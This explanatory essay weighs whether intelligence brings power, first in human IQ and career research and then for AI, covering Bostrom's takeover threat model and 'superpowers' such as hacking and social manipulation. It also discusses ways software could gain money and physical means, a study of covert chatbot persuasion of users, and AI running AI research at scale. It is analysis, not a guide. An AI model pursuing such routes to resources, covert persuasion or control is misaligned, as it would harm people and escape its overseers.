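If test scores and performance correlate at 0.5 in the whole population (r = 0.5), and the standard deviation of scores in a selected group is half that of the population (u = 0.5), the correlation within the group falls to about 0.28. A study of surgeons alone would therefore understate how much intelligence helps people become good surgeons. The Swedish comparisons largely avoid this problem because they include nearly all men.

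Clever people may also not want power. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and colleagues think many of the most intelligent people cannot imagine being a chief executive, and may feel that the pay does not make up for the pressure and uncertainty. Such reluctance would explain why doctors outscore parliamentarians, who earn more. The averages do not show how many doctors would have succeeded in politics if they had tried. Comparing winning and losing candidates would help, because all of them sought office.

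Finally, winning people's trust takes intelligence that the tests do not measure. A good politician predicts how voters and rivals will react and plans accordingly, and both skills are part of intelligence. On this view, Patel's examples show only that written tests are too narrow. But then any skill that brings power could count as social intelligence, and the claim would again be true by definition.

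The Swedish interviews avoid this problem because psychologists rated the men at 18, long before any of them ran a company. Chief executives differed from other professionals more in these ratings than in cognitive scores. But the ratings included persistence and emotional stability, which are not forms of intelligence, so they support a broader idea of ability without showing that social intelligence in particular was responsible for the difference.

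### Clever people and clever countries

Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and was buried in an unmarked grave. Patel uses him as an example of how intelligence can benefit a country more than the person who has it. Britain had many people like Trevithick, and their inventions helped it build a global empire.

Patel takes the general argument from the economist Garett Jones. A person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, but a country's average IQ correlates strongly with its prosperity. Jones thinks this is because a person's intelligence also affects other people. More intelligent societies save more, cooperate better and can organise difficult projects such as making computer chips.

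The difference in correlations does not prove this, because averaging alone could produce it. If each person's income depended slightly on intelligence and mostly on chance, good and bad luck would cancel out across millions of people. Countries' average incomes would then closely follow their average intelligence, even if nobody benefited from other people's intelligence.

A better test is how much income changes with each IQ point. Jones estimates that one extra point goes with about 1% more pay for an individual, but about 6% more output per person for a country. Over 15 points, that comes to 16% more pay for an individual and 2.4 times the output per person for a country, a difference that luck cannot explain.

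Experiments give some support to Jones's explanation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do best together if both cooperate, but each can gain in the short run by betraying the other. In 2008, Jones compared experiments at different American universities and found that students cooperated 5–8% more often for every extra 100 points on their university's average entrance-test score.

Evidence from small military teams is mixed. Graham and colleagues describe an Israeli study in which commanders ranked tank crews after two months together. Crews of three high-ability soldiers did better than expected from their members' individual abilities, and crews of three low-ability soldiers did worse. In the American signals teams, however, each extra high-scoring member added about the same amount to the team's chance of success.

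The national IQ figures are much less reliable than the Swedish or American military data. Many studies have used a collection by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who filled gaps for some countries with averages from their neighbours. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish home for people with developmental disabilities. Lynn and Vanhanen put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70, but Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed studies from the region in 2010 and estimated about 82. Even the higher figure may be misleading, because the tests may not measure the same abilities where children have had little schooling.

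Scores on international school tests come from better samples, and they are also strongly linked to economic growth. But prosperity can itself raise scores. Average IQ scores rose by about three points per decade in many countries during the twentieth century, too fast for genetic change to explain. Better schooling and nutrition probably contributed, and rich countries can afford more of both.

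## Whether more intelligent machines would outcompete people

Some researchers expect a much larger gap in intelligence between machines and people than between a Swedish doctor and an average Swede. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extended his argument about human dominance to machines, writing that one with much greater general intelligence than ours could become extremely powerful, possibly beyond human control. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, gives a stronger version of his premise, that such a system would be able to bring any resources on Earth, including people, under its control. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die.

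People would start with large advantages. They number about eight billion, own the factories and power stations, and command the armies. The law lets them hold property, sign contracts and run for office, but doesn't let software do any of these. Those who forecast that machines would win expect enough intelligence to overcome all these advantages. In odds chess, where the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, greater skill makes up for some missing pieces but not for all of them. The outcome would therefore depend largely on the size of the machines' lead in intelligence and what that lead could achieve outside a fixed contest.

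### Bostrom's three forms and six superpowers

Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 5* (2014) summarises three ways Bostrom says a mind could surpass ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and suits jobs that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence can do mental work that is beyond people in practice, much as people can do work that is beyond chimpanzees.

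The three forms suit different tasks. In Grace's example, someone who worked ten times as fast would find a fact online in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one. Bostrom thinks any of the three could eventually build the others, so the differences would matter most at the beginning.

He also expects machines to have better hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a computer chip runs about two billion cycles, ten million times as many. Signals travel about two million times as fast between electronic parts as along nerves. But a single thought may take a huge number of cycles, so an AI system does not think ten million times as fast as a person.

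*Superintelligence 8*, the guide to a later chapter, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI system gain control of the world. Barak and Edelman assessed each in their 2022 essay.

| Superpower | What it could provide | Barak and Edelman's view |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | The other five abilities | Possible, but computing power may set limits |
| Strategy | Distant goals, despite opposition | Little advantage over people |
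| Social manipulation | Human support | Sceptical |
| Hacking | Computers, money, infrastructure | A job for specialists, not leaders |
| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance, spacecraft | A job for specialists, not leaders |
| Economic productivity | Money | A job for specialists, not leaders |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. A system with all six superpowers would therefore win almost by definition. The dispute is about whether any system could get that far ahead.

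The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the guide quotes, doubted that power grows in step with intelligence. Brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, without giving any animal power comparable to ours. A superintelligence might therefore gain as little advantage over us from its intelligence as an elephant gains over a mouse from its larger brain. One possible answer, from a reader's comment, is that humans are just above the threshold for building up knowledge over generations. That would explain why elephants gained so little from their large brains, but it does not show that there is a second threshold above us.

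Barak and Edelman suspect that greater intelligence would not give machines a decisive advantage over people. Once a computer passes a fairly low level of complexity, it can run any program, given enough memory and time. They think that people with language, printing and the internet have passed a similar point, and that their total resources, rather than the power of each brain, now limit what they can do.

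### How software could obtain physical means

Software affects the physical world only through people who act on its output and machines that take its commands. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even a system that only writes text can have a lot of influence if people or other programs do what it recommends.

Money is the most flexible resource, because it can buy labour, equipment and computing power. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media. Fans then gave it a cryptocurrency that it had promoted, and its holdings rose to more than $1 million. But its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the accounts, so he still decided how to spend the money.

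Persuasion can bring help without payment, as it did for Cortés, whose allies supplied nearly all of his army. Research could produce better weapons or medicines, but someone still has to make them, just as the atomic bomb required factories as well as research. Machines can replace some of these people. Drones, factory robots and laboratory equipment already run on software, and the more of them there are, the less human help an AI system would need.

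Grace thinks that law and custom would hold this process back. A person's power today depends on whether others employ them, listen to them or elect them, and people may choose not to do any of this for machines. AI systems do not need to be paid to work, so the money they earn would go to their owners. Patel's point that power comes from authority and trust supports the same conclusion.

This objection is strong as long as owners make the important decisions themselves. But owners compete with each other, and a firm that lets its AI system set prices and place orders may do better than one whose managers check everything. Its rivals would then have a reason to copy it. People could remain the legal owners while machines made more and more of the decisions.

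### Planning in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman accept that machines may become far better than people at processing information, but doubt that this would help much with long-term plans. A sophisticated model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a rule of thumb, but three months ahead, neither can do much better than the seasonal average. They expect the same in business and politics, where the outcome depends on many people reacting to one another, so they think an "AI engineer" would be much more useful than an "AI CEO".

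A simple model shows what is right about this. If a plan has k steps and each goes as expected with probability q, the whole plan works with probability

qᵏ

A planner who gets each step right 90% of the time completes a three-step plan 73% of the time. A planner who gets each step right 80% of the time completes it 51% of the time. With 20 steps, the figures fall to 12% and 1%, so the better planner is about ten times as likely to succeed, but both will probably fail.

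A sensible planner would take one step, look at the result and plan again, rather than rely on 20 guesses in a row. It would then need to predict better only a short way ahead, repeatedly. One reader of the essay also objected that an AI system has to find only one long plan that works, so showing that such plans usually fail is not enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to a similar objection in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They say that even a superintelligence would not know everything, such as the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but that people could not tell whether its estimate was too high or too low. They compare this to share prices, which are often wrong in ways that very few traders can predict. To have an advantage in a contest, a side needs only to be less wrong than its opponent. Yet if chance decides most of the outcome, a slight advantage in accuracy may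 matter less than having more money or soldiers.

A modest gain in foresight can matter, as with hurricanes. Suppose an AI model forecasts them three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. If errors grow roughly in proportion to time, the new model's errors are a third smaller at any given range. The extra day would be very valuable to people organising an evacuation. But Grace guessed in 2022 that AI probably could not predict the weather much further ahead than people can.

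### People with AI of their own

Barak and Edelman argue that people competing with AI would have AI tools of their own, unlike a chess player who faces an engine alone. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. If AI is valuable mostly for work such as engineering, both firms get nearly all of its value. People could also judge that work without trusting the machine's long-term aims, because they can test a bridge design or a piece of software as soon as it is finished.

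Grace adds that an ability built into a mind still has an advantage over a tool, but mostly in small, quick tasks. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries than someone who would need to get out a calculator, but anyone buying a house has time to use one. AI systems that act by themselves would therefore have their largest advantage in fast-changing situations and a much smaller one in big decisions that people make slowly.

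A reader replied that if a machine is better than a person, then two machines working together should be better than a person and a machine. This eventually happened in chess. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and engines consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. But they know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, and they presume that the human partners no longer had anything to add.

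Something similar may be happening in weather forecasting. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the official American forecasts did. The forecasters could consult the model, so in this case people with an AI tool did worse than the tool alone. The forecasters still issue the official forecasts, so a tool can outperform its users without taking over their authority.

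### What has changed since 2022

Some premises of both 2022 essays are now out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. They expected long tasks to be especially hard to learn, because a system can't learn from a reward at the end if it never gets there. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, 37% of attempts at a 100-step task reach the end, but only about one in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step task do.

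Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that reason through mathematics and write software. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The same formula helps explain how they could improve so quickly. If the chance of hitting a dead end at each step falls from 1% to 0.1%, an agent is about as likely to finish a 1,000-step task as it previously was to finish a 100-step one.

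Grace described a possible future in which people mostly wanted systems that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture, without pursuing goals in the world. Companies now sell agents that carry out whole projects. But a day's work is still very different from a strategy that takes years. There is no comparable evidence that machines can run companies or governments better than people do, so that part of Barak and Edelman's argument has not been refuted.

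### How much better can anyone do?

A machine can greatly surpass people only at tasks where human performance leaves a lot of room for improvement. Grace suggests that forks may already be 95% as good as they can be, so even a brilliant designer could improve them only slightly. There is more room for improvement where people use clumsy methods, as they did in arithmetic before calculators, or where slow thinking holds up the work. Grace guesses there is a lot of room overall, but nobody has measured it for the tasks that bring power.

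In contests, one side's improvement can cancel out the other's. Grace imagines superhuman prosecutors facing superhuman defence lawyers, with verdicts much as they were before. The improvements cancel out only if both sides have equally good machines. Another reader replied that being only slightly better at business could be enough for an AI system to drive out most competitors. Grace agrees that machines could beat people in such contests and doubts only that they would gain more from winning than people did. But beating people would be enough to put machines in charge, even if they gained no more from it than people did.

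### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal technologies although both transformed society. They think people can keep limiting AI's power even as its capability grows. In slides for a talk on the subject, Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions, so a test score may mean little in practice.

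According to Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan expects the effects of AI to arrive slowly, because better methods must first become useful products, which people then have to adopt. He also expects people and AI to divide the work.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the website LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier inventions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, another reply, points out that when engines took over from muscles, people moved to work that used their brains. If machines take over that work as well, it is not clear what people would move to.

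Slow adoption is valuable because it gives people time to notice problems and change course, but it does not determine who will have power in the end. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability does not automatically bring power, since people have to hand over the authority. But people may still hand it over gradually, through many decisions that are each profitable.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They expected AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

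### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than trained human persuaders. They had people in Britain discuss a policy online with either a person or an AI system, without telling them which. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured how far each participant's agreement with the policy moved on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with people who had chatted about something else.

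| Persuader | Preparation | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | About three hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 points |
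| AI | Instructions to use facts | About 13 points |

Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it exactly tied with the coached debaters, who were champions trained to beat it. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted how persuasive each group was better than the number of true claims did.

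In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. This is only a mild test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because giving a few pence to children in need barely conflicts with anyone's interests.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

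People in these experiments had agreed to a long conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people who had not. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against their opinion of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used the ordinary version, then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

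The open conversation moved support for the policy by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert arguments moved it by one point, too little to distinguish from chance, although a more sensitive scale showed a small effect. The chatbot found an opportunity to argue in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people in the covert group never saw an argument. People who saw arguments in more conversations were no more persuaded. On average, people in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

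The two experiments are compatible. If a chatbot has a million users, a shift of one percentage point changes 10,000 minds. One open conversation each with about 48,000 people would change as many (10,000/0.21), at least for a while. But getting 48,000 people to sit through a conversation is difficult, because people still decide how much attention to give an AI, even one that can persuade them.

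### AI that does AI research

Bostrom thought that the ability to improve AI might be the most important superpower, because an AI that had it could develop the others. AI companies have begun to use AI to improve AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that OpenAI had published an account of how AI was speeding up the company's AI research.

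How much faster a whole project can go depends on what the AI does badly. As a made-up example, suppose researchers spend half their time monitoring training runs and half writing the code that serves models to users. AI agents can do 80% of the monitoring but only 25% of the coding, and checking their work takes no time. The share of the work left for people is

0.5 × (1 − 0.8) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.48

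so the researchers could get through about twice as much. If the agents became perfect at monitoring, the share would fall only to 0.375, because most of what remained would be the code. Progress then depends on the agents' weakest skill, and on how long experiments take to run.

Grace warned that we can identify a feedback loop in which AI improves AI without knowing whether it is fast or slow. Kahn reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that faster progress was creating new dangers, hoped AI companies would voluntarily slow down and wanted mandatory safety rules.

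### More like an organisation than a person

Grace argues that people overestimate what one superhuman machine could do because they compare it with one person. If 100,000 people need several years to develop a weapon, a machine somewhat cleverer than a person should not be able to do it alone. That is right for a single machine, but once developers have trained a model, they can run as many copies as their computers allow.

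Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies, each working five times as fast as a person. They work 168 hours a week, compared with 40 for a person, so they do as much as

100,000 × 5 × 168/40 = 2.1 million

full-time workers, about 17 times as many people as the Manhattan Project employed in 1944. These would all be mental workers, however, and most of the people on the Manhattan Project were not there to think.

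Copies also avoid some of the losses that human groups suffer. A person needs about twenty years of upbringing and education, but copying a trained model takes very little time. The Polar Inuit forgot how to make kayaks when their most knowledgeable members died, whereas a model's skills survive as long as someone keeps the files. Today's copies do not automatically have access to one another's conversations, but they can read the same notes, and developers can train the next version on what thousands of them have done.

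In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace observes that large organisations react more slowly than their members. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can respond at once, but only by following procedures the company worked out long before. An organisation of fast copies with a shared memory could think about the theft collectively while it was happening.

Results do not grow in proportion to the number of copies. One reader of the guide counted significant scientific advances and estimated that the number per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries first. Output per machine could fall too, whether because each added researcher contributes less or because the easy discoveries are gone. Copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots, whereas a human team can include people who approach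 a problem differently.

People already live alongside organisations far more capable than any individual. Grace points out that the argument about superintelligence applies almost word for word to large companies. These companies pursue goals that differ from everyone else's and seek power, yet people mostly keep them under control. One reason is that companies are made of people, who can refuse an order, resign or go to the police. A company that relied on copies of a single model would have far fewer people who could do so.
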